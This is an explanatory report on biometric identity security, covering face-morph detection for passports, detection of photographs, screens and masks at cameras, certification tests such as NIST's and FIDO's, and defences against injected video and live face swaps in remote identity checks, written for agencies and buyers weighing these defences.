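Many published results use a false detection rate of 1%, more than three times NIST's current limit. At that rate, progress on high-quality morphs made by hand has been fast. The first three rows come from Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, and the last is the vendor secunet's own account of its NIST result:

| Date or version | Best result reported | Morphs caught at about 1% false detections |
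|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | All four detectors tested | 0% |
| September 2021 | A single-image detector | 1.5% |
| November 2022 | secunet's differential detector | 64.3% |
| Later secunet version | The same company's differential detector | 82% |

The secunet detector catches 94% of morphs if the operator accepts about 4% false detections, but it can catch far fewer at stricter limits. In 2022, secunet's detector missed every morph when the false detection rate was 0.1%, so the 82% figure can't be assumed to hold at the 0.3% rate in NIST's table.

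Detection rates also depend on the tool that made the morph. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false detection rate when their training included examples from the same tool, but well below 40% when it did not. Differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% in the best cases and were more consistent across tools. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example of the problem. At a 1% false detection rate, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs, except that one from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own software.

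Many passport offices scan photographs they receive by post, and printing and scanning make morphs even harder to detect. In the 2020 tests, the Bologna detector's miss rate rose by 49% when familiar morphs were printed and scanned. Most of the other detectors instead flagged nearly every scanned photograph as a morph. *Printed and Scanned* found that single-image detectors were still fragile in 2026.

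In *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, Marriott (2025) tested a detector from the company IDEMIA and found that light compression did not make it miss more morphs, though lower image quality raised the number of false alarms. Marriott recommends at least 20 kB for a small cropped face. A photograph stored in a QR code has only about 1 kB, which is too little for reliable detection, so he would allow such codes only for photographs captured under secure conditions.

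Differential detectors can also miss many morphs made by one method while catching those made by others. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tested a system that follows written instructions, using 40 morphs from each of three methods. With the best instructions, the system caught every morph from two of the methods but missed 23 of the 40 made by landmark warping, an older technique that lines up points such as the corners of the eyes before blending. The overall miss rate of 19% doesn't show that difference. Even a perfect score on 40 morphs is compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%, so an agency should ask for results by method and the number of morphs tested for each.

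Researchers are trying to make detectors less dependent on known morphing tools. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes SelfMAD, which trains a detector on imitations of the traces that morphing leaves rather than on actual morphs. Another method, demorphing, tries to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the passport photograph and the live picture. Others use the short videos that some gates record, so the system can discard blurred frames. A competition for video-based detection drew 24 valid entries in 2026, but one of the researchers involved said the field still needs larger datasets.

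### Can people learn to spot morphs?

Human inspection found most of the known cases, which seems a good reason to train more inspectors. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 volunteers to act as passport officers and compare a traveller's photograph with a picture in a passport frame. The volunteers, who did not know that some of the pictures were morphs, accepted 68% of the 50/50 morphs and 8% of the unaltered photographs of a different person.

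The researchers then gave 42 other volunteers a short briefing, an example and a "morph" button. Acceptance of the 50/50 morphs fell to 21%. Individual volunteers spotted between 14% and 100% of those morphs. People who were good at noticing that two unaltered photographs showed different people tended to do better, but excellent face matchers could still be very poor at spotting morphs.

That improvement, measured in the published experiment, is much larger than the one Robertson described more recently at the European workshop. According to Biometric Update, Robertson said that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of 50/50 morphs and that making them aware of the problem improved results by only 10 percent. Better images seem to cancel most of the benefit. The volunteers in 2017 learned to look for "the ghost outline of another face", which a careful forger removes. *Face morphing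 attacks* repeated the exercise with higher-quality morphs and found no significant benefit from tips or training, even though the researchers had written the tips for those particular morphs. A fairly basic computer model did better than the volunteers.

Morphs are even harder to spot when there is nothing to compare the photograph with. In their 2018 study, Robertson and colleagues showed 80 people arrays of ten photographs, half of them morphs. At first the participants caught about half of the morphs and wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the genuine photographs. After simple guidance, one group caught about 70% of the morphs. A second group, which also practised with feedback, caught 79%. Both groups still flagged 7% of the genuine photographs. At that rate, an office with a million honest applications would have 70,000 false alarms. The morphs came from the 2017 set, so the gains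 may not carry over to more convincing ones.

Robertson recommends choosing border staff for natural talent, and super-recognisers would probably help with lookalikes. It is less clear that they would help with morphs, given how badly some of the best matchers did in his experiment. An agency should test candidates on good morphs, mixed into a much larger number of genuine photographs.

### Why most alarms will be false

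Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when morphs are rare. Assume that 1,000,000 travellers pass through a country's gates and that 10 of them carry morphs. A detector that catches 80% of morphs finds 8. At NIST's false detection rate of 0.3%, it also flags

999,990 × 0.003 ≈ 3,000

honest travellers. There are then about 3,008 alarms, of which 8 are real, or 1 in 376. The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of morphs:

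| Morphs per million travellers (assumed) | Caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 3,000 | 1 in 376 |
| 100 | 80 | about 3,000 | 1 in 38 |
| 1,000 | 800 | about 3,000 | about 1 in 5 |

Assuming that 80% of morphs are detected is generous at such a low false detection rate, since secunet detected 82% at a false detection rate of about 1%. A 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms here, so with 8 morphs caught, only about 1 alarm in 1,250 would be real.

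The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that a traveller has a morph 266-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 376. But that is too low for an officer to treat a flagged traveller as a likely criminal. If each alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, the 3,008 alarms take about 500 hours, or more than 60 hours for each morph caught. The officer must also recognise a real morph after hundreds of false alarms. At the 2022 conference, Una Kelly suggested that people would probably perform worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the images were morphs. Most laboratory tests avoid that difficulty by including many morphs.

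### Choosing a threshold

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the detector according to the estimated threat and the number of alarms that staff can investigate. For example, a passport office that receives 20,000 applications a day and can examine 60 closely could start by setting the detector to a false detection rate of 60/20,000, or 0.3%. It would then find out from tests how many morphs the detector misses at that setting, and decide whether to hire more reviewers.

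The guide suggests two ways to keep an automated gate from delaying too many honest travellers. The agency could make the face matcher slightly less strict and accept that more impostors may pass, but this partly defeats the purpose because more morphs would match too. It could instead skip morph detection for passports from countries known to take applicants' photographs under supervision. That seems better, as long as the gate also checks the date of issue, because a passport issued before the country adopted supervised photography may still contain a photograph sent by post.

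The office can use a more sensitive detector setting for remote enrolment, since it can send anyone flagged to a staffed site. According to the guide, this assumes such sites are easy to reach.

An agency that is unsure of its threat level can first run the detector without letting it affect anyone's journey, and investigate the flagged cases afterwards. Ngan suggested this at the 2026 workshop, citing a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs at a 1% false positive rate. Such a trial would also begin to measure the prevalence of morphs, which the calculation above guessed.

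### Investigating an alarm

Someone at the 2022 conference asked how police officers could tell whether an alarm was false, and the log records no answer. The 2025 guide includes a procedure for this. When a single-image detector flags an application, the office first looks for visible traces of blending and checks the file's metadata, which may include the name of the editing software or a date that contradicts the application. A careful fraudster, however, will have changed the metadata.

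For a renewal, the office can then compare the new photograph with all earlier ones of the applicant, using a differential detector, a face matcher and a human examiner. It can also search its whole database for matches. An ordinary renewal photograph should return the applicant with a very high score, while a morph may return the applicant, the other person or both, with high but somewhat reduced scores. In 2022, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka found this promising for renewals and ineffective for new applicants with no photographs in the database. If doubts remain, the guide recommends rejecting the application, keeping the evidence and asking for a photograph taken at a trusted site.

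At a border, the officer has the traveller as well. The guide recommends sending the person to a secondary inspection, where staff look for a scar, mole or ear shape that appears in only one of the pictures. They run a single-image detector if they have one and take a new, high-quality photograph. Call the passport photograph M, the gate picture X and the new photograph Y. The differential detector runs again on M and Y, and a low score suggests that the first alarm came from a poor gate picture. Staff also compare face-matching scores, which they should expect to come out in this order:

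score(M, X) < score(M, Y) < score(X, Y)

X and Y should be the most alike because they were taken on the same day, and Y should match the passport photo, M, better than X does because it is a better picture. The scores may fall in the same order when someone uses a morph, so the order alone cannot rule one out. The warning sign is a score for M and Y far below the normal score for two photos of the same person, when the passport is much less than ten years old. Ageing, injury or surgery can also lower the score, so the agency needs records of normal scores for its own travellers and cameras.

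Ngan and Grother recommend also comparing fingerprints or iris images where the passport holds them. Applicants often give these in person, which leaves less opportunity for manipulation, and the check works even when nobody can see anything wrong with the photograph.

### Taking the photograph in person

The more direct solution is to stop applicants from supplying their own pictures. In attended live enrolment, a trained staff member photographs the applicant, and the image goes straight to the issuing agency. Ngan and Grother consider this kind of prevention one of the most effective defences. Their 2022 presentation listed Norway and Sweden as examples of live enrolment and said Germany would follow in 2025.

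The alternatives differ in who can interfere with the photograph and who has to travel:

| How the agency gets the photograph | Remaining opening for a morph | Main costs | Access for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post or upload, with a single-image detector | Any morph the detector misses | Software and staff to review alarms | Easiest |
| Certified photographer with a secure link | A dishonest or careless photographer | Vetting, training and inspection | A local trip |
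| Unattended booth | Tampering, or a morph shown to the camera | Secure equipment and PAD | A local trip, possibly at any hour |
| Attended live enrolment | Dishonest staff | Offices, equipment and staff time | Possibly a long journey |

Attended enrolment is clearly the most secure. It works against new morphing tools and does not produce thousands of false alarms. However, it is harder for applicants who live far from an office, have a disability or apply from abroad, and the agency has to pay for staff. To shorten the journeys, Ngan and Grother suggest authorised photographers at places such as town halls and post offices, with vetted staff and direct, secure transmission of the photographs. If a country already takes applicants' fingerprints in person, taking the photograph at the same appointment should add little to the cost, and continuing to accept posted pictures is hard to justify.

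Detection software is cheaper to introduce and excludes nobody at the start, but honest applicants later have to explain themselves when it raises a false alarm. It makes most sense where the agency has no control over enrolment. A border force cannot decide how other countries take their passport photographs, and a country that changes its own rules today may still have ten-year passports with photographs sent in by post in use for another decade. For those passports, a differential detector can use the live picture taken at the gate as the second photograph it needs.

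## Detecting photographs, screens and masks at the camera

A live picture taken at the gate helps to expose a morph only if it shows the traveller's real face. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a false face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. Fingerprint checks would have stopped the Slovenian passport fraud, but a fingerprint reader can also accept a false finger.

### What each artefact fails to reproduce

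An artefact can copy only those features of a face that its maker had a record of. A photograph from social media, for example, records the face's colours but not its depth or movement.

| Artefact | What it copies | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | Colours and features | Depth, movement, the way skin scatters light |
| Photograph or video on a screen | Colours and features, and movement in a video | Depth, a natural response to light in the room |
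| Paper mask | Features and a rough shape | Facial movement, skin texture |
| Silicone mask | Shape, colour and some movement | Fine expressions, pulse, often the way skin reflects infrared light |
| Textured contact lens | An iris pattern, or one that hides the wearer's own | The depth of a real iris and its changes as the pupil opens and closes |
| False fingerprint | The ridges | Sweat, veins and often pores |

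*FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, sorts artefacts into three levels by the time, skill, equipment and source material needed to make them. Level A artefacts take a layperson less than a day to make and include prints, photographs on screens and simple deepfake videos made from one picture. Level B artefacts take up to a week and include paper masks and videos of the victim. Level C artefacts include silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes. The levels describe the attacker's effort, and a Level C artefact isn't always the hardest to detect.

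### The physical cues

Presentation attack detection (PAD) software often starts by examining the image's texture. Printers leave patterns of dots, and the grid of pixels on a screen can interfere with the camera's grid to produce wavy bands. A neural network learns to recognise these traces from examples of real and false faces. This method needs only an ordinary picture, but it may miss an artefact unlike those in its training data, and heavy image compression can remove the traces.

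A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, for example by projecting a pattern of dots or timing the return of a light pulse. These measurements clearly show that a print or screen is flat. A phone without such a sensor can get a similar cue if the user brings the camera closer. Suppose the tip of the nose is 40 cm from the camera and the ears are 12 cm farther back. If the phone moves 15 cm closer, the nose grows in the image by a factor of 40/25 = 1.6, while the ears grow by only 52/37, or about 1.4. In a flat photograph held parallel to the phone, both grow by the same factor. Neither check gives much protection against a mask, because a mask has depth like a real face.

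Some cameras use near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Skin, paper and silicone can reflect it differently, and the FIDO Alliance notes that most phone and tablet displays may not work for attacks on such a camera. But some prints still show a face in infrared, so a laboratory has to test them on the actual camera.

A phone can also use visible light to detect a false face, by flashing colours on its screen and measuring how the light falls on the user. A flat print brightens more evenly than a real face, which has highlights and shadows that move. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) describes a version in which the phone shows a series of random shapes and checks for their reflections in the user's eyes. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, presented it as a defence against deepfakes.

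Movement gives further evidence that a face is real. People blink and shift slightly, and their skin changes colour very faintly with each heartbeat. A still photograph shows none of this, but a video can reproduce the blinking, and someone wearing a mask with eye holes blinks naturally.

Challenge-response checks require a response that an attacker cannot predict. If a screen flashes six times, each time in one of four colours chosen at random, a video recorded beforehand has a 1 in 4,096 (4⁶) chance of containing the right sequence. Asking the user to turn their head works the same way, but with fewer possibilities. These checks are weak against silicone masks, because the wearer can turn their head when asked and the mask reflects the coloured light in the right order. Spoken or visual instructions can also exclude users with disabilities.

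### What is available at a gate and on a phone

A border agency can choose the camera and fix the lighting at its gates. It can add infrared lamps, depth sensors and a second camera, and collect a short video as the traveller approaches. It can also ask travellers to turn or blink, but this slows the queue. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, note that the cameras at some countries' border control points have no presentation attack detection (PAD) hardware, so software on a remote server has to detect attacks from the image alone. The software then lacks much of the evidence that a controlled environment could provide.

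A bank has to work with whatever phone the customer owns. Every ordinary smartphone has a colour camera and a screen that can light the face, so the bank can check texture, movement, reflected light and responses to challenges. Some phones also have infrared and depth sensors for unlocking the device, but a bank that required them would exclude many customers. The bank also has a harder time trusting data from the phone, because software can replace the camera's output with false data.

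### Counting the misses for each artefact

The standard for testing PAD is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It groups artefacts into species, meaning artefacts made by the same method but copied from different people. Its two main error rates are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

APCER = (attacks of one species that the detector classifies as real) / (all attacks of that species)

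BPCER = (real users whom the detector classifies as attacks) / (all real users)

Both rates depend on the detector's threshold and describe the detector alone, whereas the IAPAR also depends on whether the artefact matches the victim.

Testers report the APCER separately for each species because attackers choose the artefact that works. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 species 150 times each, and the detector stops every attack from 13 of them but misses 140 of the 150 attacks from the last. The average miss rate is 140/2,100, or 6.7%, but an attacker who uses the last species gets past the detector 93% of the time.

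Under FIDO's rules, each make and model of printer and each type of screen counts as a separate species. A product tested against six species may therefore have faced little more than six kinds of photograph, so a buyer should ask which species were used, as well as how many.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

NIST's evaluation, which took entries in January and February 2023, is still an unusually detailed public comparison. Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of real faces. The attacks were all publicly documented, but NIST did not tell developers in advance which ones it would use. Afterwards it named the types that several developers could detect well and kept the others secret.

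The table gives the best results for impersonation in still images. The third column shows how many attacks the detector missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of real faces. The last column shows how many real faces it wrongly flagged when it missed 1% of attacks.

| Attack | Attack images | Lowest APCER at 1% BPCER | Lowest BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, with its frame and the attacker's hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
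| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

No algorithm was best in every row, and only a small percentage of the 82 performed notably well. The table therefore shows what the algorithms achieved between them, and a buyer of a single product should expect worse results. Combining products may help. When NIST added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the result beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category.

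The leading algorithm detected the silicone masks more easily than some of the undisclosed attacks, even though such masks are expensive and FIDO places them in Level C. But the 207 images showed only one kind of mask, and a better-made one might be harder to detect. Zooming in raised every algorithm's error rates on prints and screens, in some cases considerably. This suggests the algorithms had relied partly on seeing the edge of the paper or the attacker's fingers, which a competent attacker keeps out of view.

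NIST suggests fixing the BPCER where fraud is rare and delays are a serious problem, as at an eGate, and fixing the APCER where fraud is expensive, as in access to a bank account. Even with the best algorithm, a bank that fixed the APCER to miss only 1% of Type 4 attacks would reject 20% of logins by real customers. It would probably do better to add another cue than to tighten the threshold that far.

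Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation. NIST tested 27 of the algorithms on detecting people trying to avoid recognition, and included the same silicone mask images. At a 1% BPCER, the best miss rate was 5% for evasion, compared with 0% for impersonation. For type 4, it was 62%, compared with 13%. An agency worried about people evading a watchlist should ask for the evasion result, which a vendor may not advertise.

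The test covered only passive software, which examines an image without asking the user to do anything. It did not cover infrared, depth sensors, flashing lights or challenges, so its results are a poor guide to gates or apps that use them. Video improved the results of some algorithms but not others.

A Department of Homeland Security test was closer to everyday use because it ran complete systems on real phones. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, the department tested 21 systems, 15 of them passive. ID R&D, a company owned by Mitek, identified one of the anonymised entries as its own. That entry missed no attacks and met the 3% limit for wrongly flagged real users on both Android phones, but not on an iPhone 14. The only other passive system that stopped every attack exceeded the limit on all three phones. Although the vendor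 chose to publish its own good result, the result shows that the same software can wrongly flag real users at different rates on different phones, so a bank should test on the models its customers use.

### What a test with no successes proves

Vendors often advertise that no attack succeeded. Biometric Update's *Five vendors clear iBeta PAD Level 2 as biometric security benchmark rises* reports this result for five products tested by iBeta, an accredited US laboratory. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many attacks the laboratory tried.

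Suppose a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts with one species and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%

When n attempts produce no errors, the limit is approximately 3/n. That is about 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. If the 300 attempts are spread evenly over six species, each species gets only 50, and the limit for each is about 6%.

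The upper limit also depends on the confidence level. For its ordinary matching tests, FIDO uses 80% confidence, which gives 1.61/n instead of 3/n. The same 300 trials without an error would then give an upper limit of about 0.5%. A buyer comparing two laboratories should first convert their results to the same confidence level.

The attempts are also rarely independent. If a tester makes one mask of each of 15 people and presents each mask 20 times, there are 300 attempts, but only 15 independent observations if each mask either always works or never does. If no mask fools the system, the upper limit on the success rate is then 18%. Testing more masks, made from different people's faces, would reduce this uncertainty much faster than presenting the same masks more times.

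None of this arithmetic covers an artefact that the laboratory did not try, or a software version that it did not test.

### What FIDO certification requires

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* describes two certification programmes, one for the biometric component of a device that signs users in and one for remote identity checks that match a selfie to the portrait on an identity document. In both, an accredited laboratory tests the complete system, including its camera, matcher and presentation attack detection (PAD). NIST's software test did not test complete systems, and it awards no certificate.

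Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance requirements prescribes six Level A and eight Level B species. The laboratory makes one artefact of each species for each of 15 people, 210 in all, and presents each artefact ten times, for 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total.

| Certification | Highest IAPAR allowed for any species | Highest IAPAR over all species |
|---|---|---|
| Device component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | No separate limit |
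| Device component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | No separate limit |
| Remote face verification, Levels 1 and 2 | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

The names of the levels are easy to misread because a higher level doesn't always have a harder attack test. For device components, the plus sign means that ordinary accuracy was tested on 245 people instead of 25, and the attack test is unchanged. For remote face verification, Levels 1 and 2 have the same attack test. Level 2 tests matching on more people and sets a stricter limit on false acceptances of zero-effort impostors, so passing it is not evidence of better protection against masks. iBeta's levels are a separate scale.

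The limits apply to the laboratory's observed counts, with no margin for chance. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks has a measured rate of 6.7% and passes, but even if the attempts were independent, its true rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck. Some clearly do; for example, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists an IAPAR of 0.00% for version 9.0.3 of iProov's Dynamic Liveness, whose certificate is valid until January 2028.

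The reported 2026 changes mostly concern ordinary accuracy. According to Biometric Update, Schuckers told a conference that version 5.0 of the requirements would bring face verification closer to NIST's digital identity guidelines, with more people in Level 2 tests and lower limits for false acceptances and false rejections. The article mentions no new artefacts or lower IAPAR limit. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 as active, so a buyer should check which version a certificate names.

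### Is a certified product secure?

There is a fairly strong case for certification over a vendor's own claim. An independent laboratory makes the artefacts, and the limits apply to every type of artefact. The laboratory also measures how often the product turns away real users, so it cannot pass by rejecting everyone. According to the FIDO Alliance, one certificate can also save many customers from running their own tests. Regulators increasingly want such evidence too. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that EU providers of legally recognised electronic trust services face an end-2026 deadline for tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching.

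Critics object that certification fixes a list of known attacks, so vendors can build a product that stops those attacks and little else. FIDO's rules partly support this objection. The laboratory must give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing", and the required species do not include Level C, so a product can earn a certificate without being tested against a silicone mask. A PAD test may also fail to reveal whether a product is vulnerable to patterns worn to mislead the matcher, which is a separate problem.

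However, the list is not completely fixed. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology. FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B in 2023, and it expects to move attacks to lower levels as knowledge of them spreads. These revisions improve later certifications, but a certificate already issued may remain valid for years while attackers learn new methods.

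It is unclear how much advance notice inflates the results. NIST gave none, and its best miss rates ranged from 0% to 13%, but its tests differed from FIDO's in too many other ways for a direct comparison. A certificate shows only that one version of a product resisted particular artefacts under particular conditions. That is a good reason to shortlist the product, but it does little to justify leaving it unattended at a gate.

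Before relying on the product, an operator should commission a smaller test with artefacts the vendor has not seen, including silicone masks if a successful impersonation would be worth the cost of making a mask. The laboratory should use the operator's cameras or its customers' phones, report the results for each type of artefact separately, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the detection software.

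## Protecting remote identity checks against injected video

Banks, benefit agencies and many other organisations now check a new customer's identity through the customer's own phone or computer. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks whether the document is genuine, the selfie shows a live person and the two faces match. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera, so no print, screen or mask appears in front of it.

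A fraudster might have a video that the victim made for another company and feed it to the bank's app in place of the camera's picture. Even a perfect liveness check would accept the video, because it shows a living person who blinks and has real skin. A perfect face matcher would also accept it, because it shows the right person and nothing in the face reveals that the recording is a month old.

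Injection attack detection (IAD) adds the missing check, that the data came from the real sensor at the time of the transaction. The attacker's success rate is then

success rate = (share of injections that IAD misses) × (share of those that pass the liveness check) × (share of those that match)

If an attacker has good footage of the right person, the second and third factors might both be 0.95, so about 90% of attempts would succeed without IAD. IAD that stopped nine attempts in ten would cut the success rate to 9%, while a more accurate matcher would not help.

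### Where false data can enter

ISO/IEC's first working draft of an injection standard, from April 2025, describes two classes of method. The attacker either uses a false capture component that looks like a real camera to the system, or replaces genuine data after capture. Replacement can happen on the device or on the way to the server, and each needs its own defences, so an operator has three places to protect:

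| Where false data enters | Classes of method | Defences | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | A virtual camera (software that appears to the computer as a webcam), external video hardware, or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) | Detection of virtual cameras and emulators; cameras that sign their pictures | Attackers can disguise their tools, and few consumer cameras sign anything |
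| App or device | An altered app or operating system that swaps the pictures before the app uses them | App and device attestation | Some honest customers have old or altered phones |
| Link to the server | Interception of the data, or a program that imitates the app | Encryption, authentication and signatures | No protection against data that was already false |

According to the draft, a computer is easier to attack than a phone because many programs can imitate a camera on it. On a phone, the attacker may need control of the operating system and skill in analysing apps. A bank can therefore make attacks harder by accepting applications only through its phone app, but it then needs another way for customers without a suitable phone to apply.

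Having a member of staff check identity over a video call does not prevent injection attacks. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that participants in Teams, Zoom and Webex calls can substitute a virtual camera for a real one without the others knowing.

### Live face swaps and the "turn your head" prompt

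Many apps prompt customers to turn their head, smile or move closer to catch old recordings, but real-time face swapping has removed much of this protection. The attacker sits in front of a camera, and a model replaces the attacker's face in each frame with the victim's while keeping the attacker's expression and head position. When the attacker follows a prompt to turn right, the victim's face in the video turns too.

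Asking for movements in a random order does not help much, because an attacker using a live face swap can follow the prompts in any order. It mainly hinders attacks prepared in advance. An app with five movements can ask for them in 5! = 120 orders, so one recording with a fixed order has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct. The ISO/IEC draft suggests more than a hundred possible orders as a barrier to such attacks. It also tells developers to choose the order on the server and encrypt the instructions. This stops an attacker from reading them early, but the app must still show each prompt to whoever is holding the phone.

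Prompts still have some value against live fakes, which, according to the draft, usually contain many defects. Some prompts are likely to expose them, such as asking the user to hold their head at an unusual angle or move an object in front of their face. This works only while face-swapping tools handle such views badly. An operator can reasonably count on head turns to stop old recordings, but should test them against current face swaps before relying on them for anything more.

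### Fraud cases and attack counts

Criminals had defeated checks based on prompted movements before live face swaps were widely available. In a case reported in 2021, Shanghai prosecutors said two suspects had turned photographs into videos of people nodding, blinking and opening their mouths, and had used altered phones to feed the videos into a tax system's face check. The suspects' group issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or US$76 million.

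In early 2024, Hong Kong police described another case, in which fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. Deepfakes had fooled face recognition at least 20 times. The police account does not specify whether the group injected the videos or held a screen up to the camera, which affects the choice of defence.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. It listed using a third-party webcam plugin during a live identity check as a warning sign. The banks' reports record suspicions, and many may never lead to a court case.

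Industry figures are far larger and harder to interpret. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, which comes from a market report and buyer's guide that the outlet produced with Goode Intelligence. If a script sends the same video 10,000 times, a vendor can count 10,000 attacks or one, and neither count shows how many accounts the fraudster opened. A better reason for concern, given by experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) in the same article, is that injection attacks are much easier to repeat in volume than presentation attacks.

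### Checking the device and signing the picture

Software can look for virtual cameras and emulators by examining the device's settings and behaviour. It can also compare the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor, since the background should shift when the phone moves. These checks stop simple tools, but a determined attacker can alter the results because the checks run on a device the attacker controls. They also flag some honest people, such as customers who installed a virtual camera to blur the background in work calls.

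App and device attestation makes the results harder to fake. A protected part of the phone holds a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The server sends a random number, and the phone uses the key to sign a statement containing that number, the state of the operating system and the identity of the app. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old statement.

Attestation describes the phone and the app but does not identify the source of the picture. The statement may remain valid if the attacker finds a flaw that the phone does not report, or if a genuine phone supplies the statement while another device supplies the video. Signed capture closes the second gap by having the phone sign the video as well:

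signature = sign(secret key, digest of the video and the server's random number)

The signature check fails if anyone changes the video after the app signs it, as with the photograph on a passport chip. But an app that receives pictures from a false camera will sign those too, just as a passport office can sign a morph. Ideally, the camera itself would sign each picture. Biometric Update reports that the EAB's experts consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras are still unprotected.

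Signing every picture in the camera can stop an attacker from injecting a face swap, but the attacker might instead display it on a screen in front of the lens. Presentation attack detection (PAD) has a chance of detecting the screen, so an operator needs both defences.

Requiring attestation can also exclude honest applicants. If 3% of 100,000 honest applicants have phones that cannot provide a valid statement, rejecting them all would turn away 3,000 people. Sending them to an unprotected web page would be worse, since any attacker could claim to have an old phone.

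### Examining the picture itself

A phone can add its own evidence to a picture, as in the eye-reflection test described earlier. An old recording will not contain the right reflections, and a face-swapping model would have to draw them in the right place at the right moment.

The phone screen's reflections in the user's eyes are very small. The front of the eye acts as a curved mirror with a radius of about 8 mm, so a screen 14 cm tall and 30 cm away produces a reflection less than 2 mm tall. If a face 15 cm wide fills 600 pixels, the reflection is about seven pixels tall. The software can probably detect whether the upper or lower half of the screen was bright, but not much detail. Glasses, sunlight and video compression make the task harder. A face swap that leaves the attacker's own eyes visible might also pass, because those eyes reflect the real screen. A bank should ask for error rates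 measured on the kinds of phones its customers use, including rates for people who wear glasses.

Other software checks the media for signs of synthesis, such as abnormal blur around the mouth, or for a resolution that the expected camera would not produce. Like a morph detector, it may miss fakes made with a tool that was absent from its training data. A genuine recording of the victim also contains no signs of synthesis to detect. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* similarly argues that spotting fake faces cannot be a complete system for detecting fraudulent media.

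The ISO/IEC draft recommends defending against both the method of injection and the false media, so that an attacker must get past both defences. If each defence independently stopped 90% of attacks, only 1% would succeed. The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one defence is more likely than average to defeat the other.

### Moving a doubtful case off the phone

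An applicant who fails a remote check, or whose phone cannot support it, may need to appear in person. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the organisation can link this visit to the unfinished online application by giving the applicant a code containing at least 64 random bits. Staff should still examine the document carefully, because they too can mistakenly accept a lookalike or a good forgery.

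A letter can provide a cheaper check that does not depend on the camera. Under the NIST guideline, an organisation can post a confirmation code to a validated address, and the code is valid for up to 21 days within the contiguous United States. A fraudster with a perfect video of the victim would then also need access to the victim's post. The guideline also requires organisations to send a notice after successful identity proofing, with instructions for people who did not apply. The notice can help someone discover the fraud sooner, though it cannot prevent it.

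### The US government's tests

DHS tests the parts of a remote identity check separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), at a test facility in Maryland. For the selfie-matching track of the 2025 round, 16 vendors supplied systems and 1,632 volunteers took part, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* gives the overall results, with medians for honest users and for the detection of artefacts and false documents:

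| Part of the check | Systems | Honest users who passed | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie matching | 16 | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Liveness | 18 | 96% | 53% of attempts with the most successful artefact |
| Document check | 7 | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents |

DHS said that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the full process. Multiplying the medians for the three checks gives the same result (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.75), so DHS may have calculated the figure this way rather than followed people through all three.

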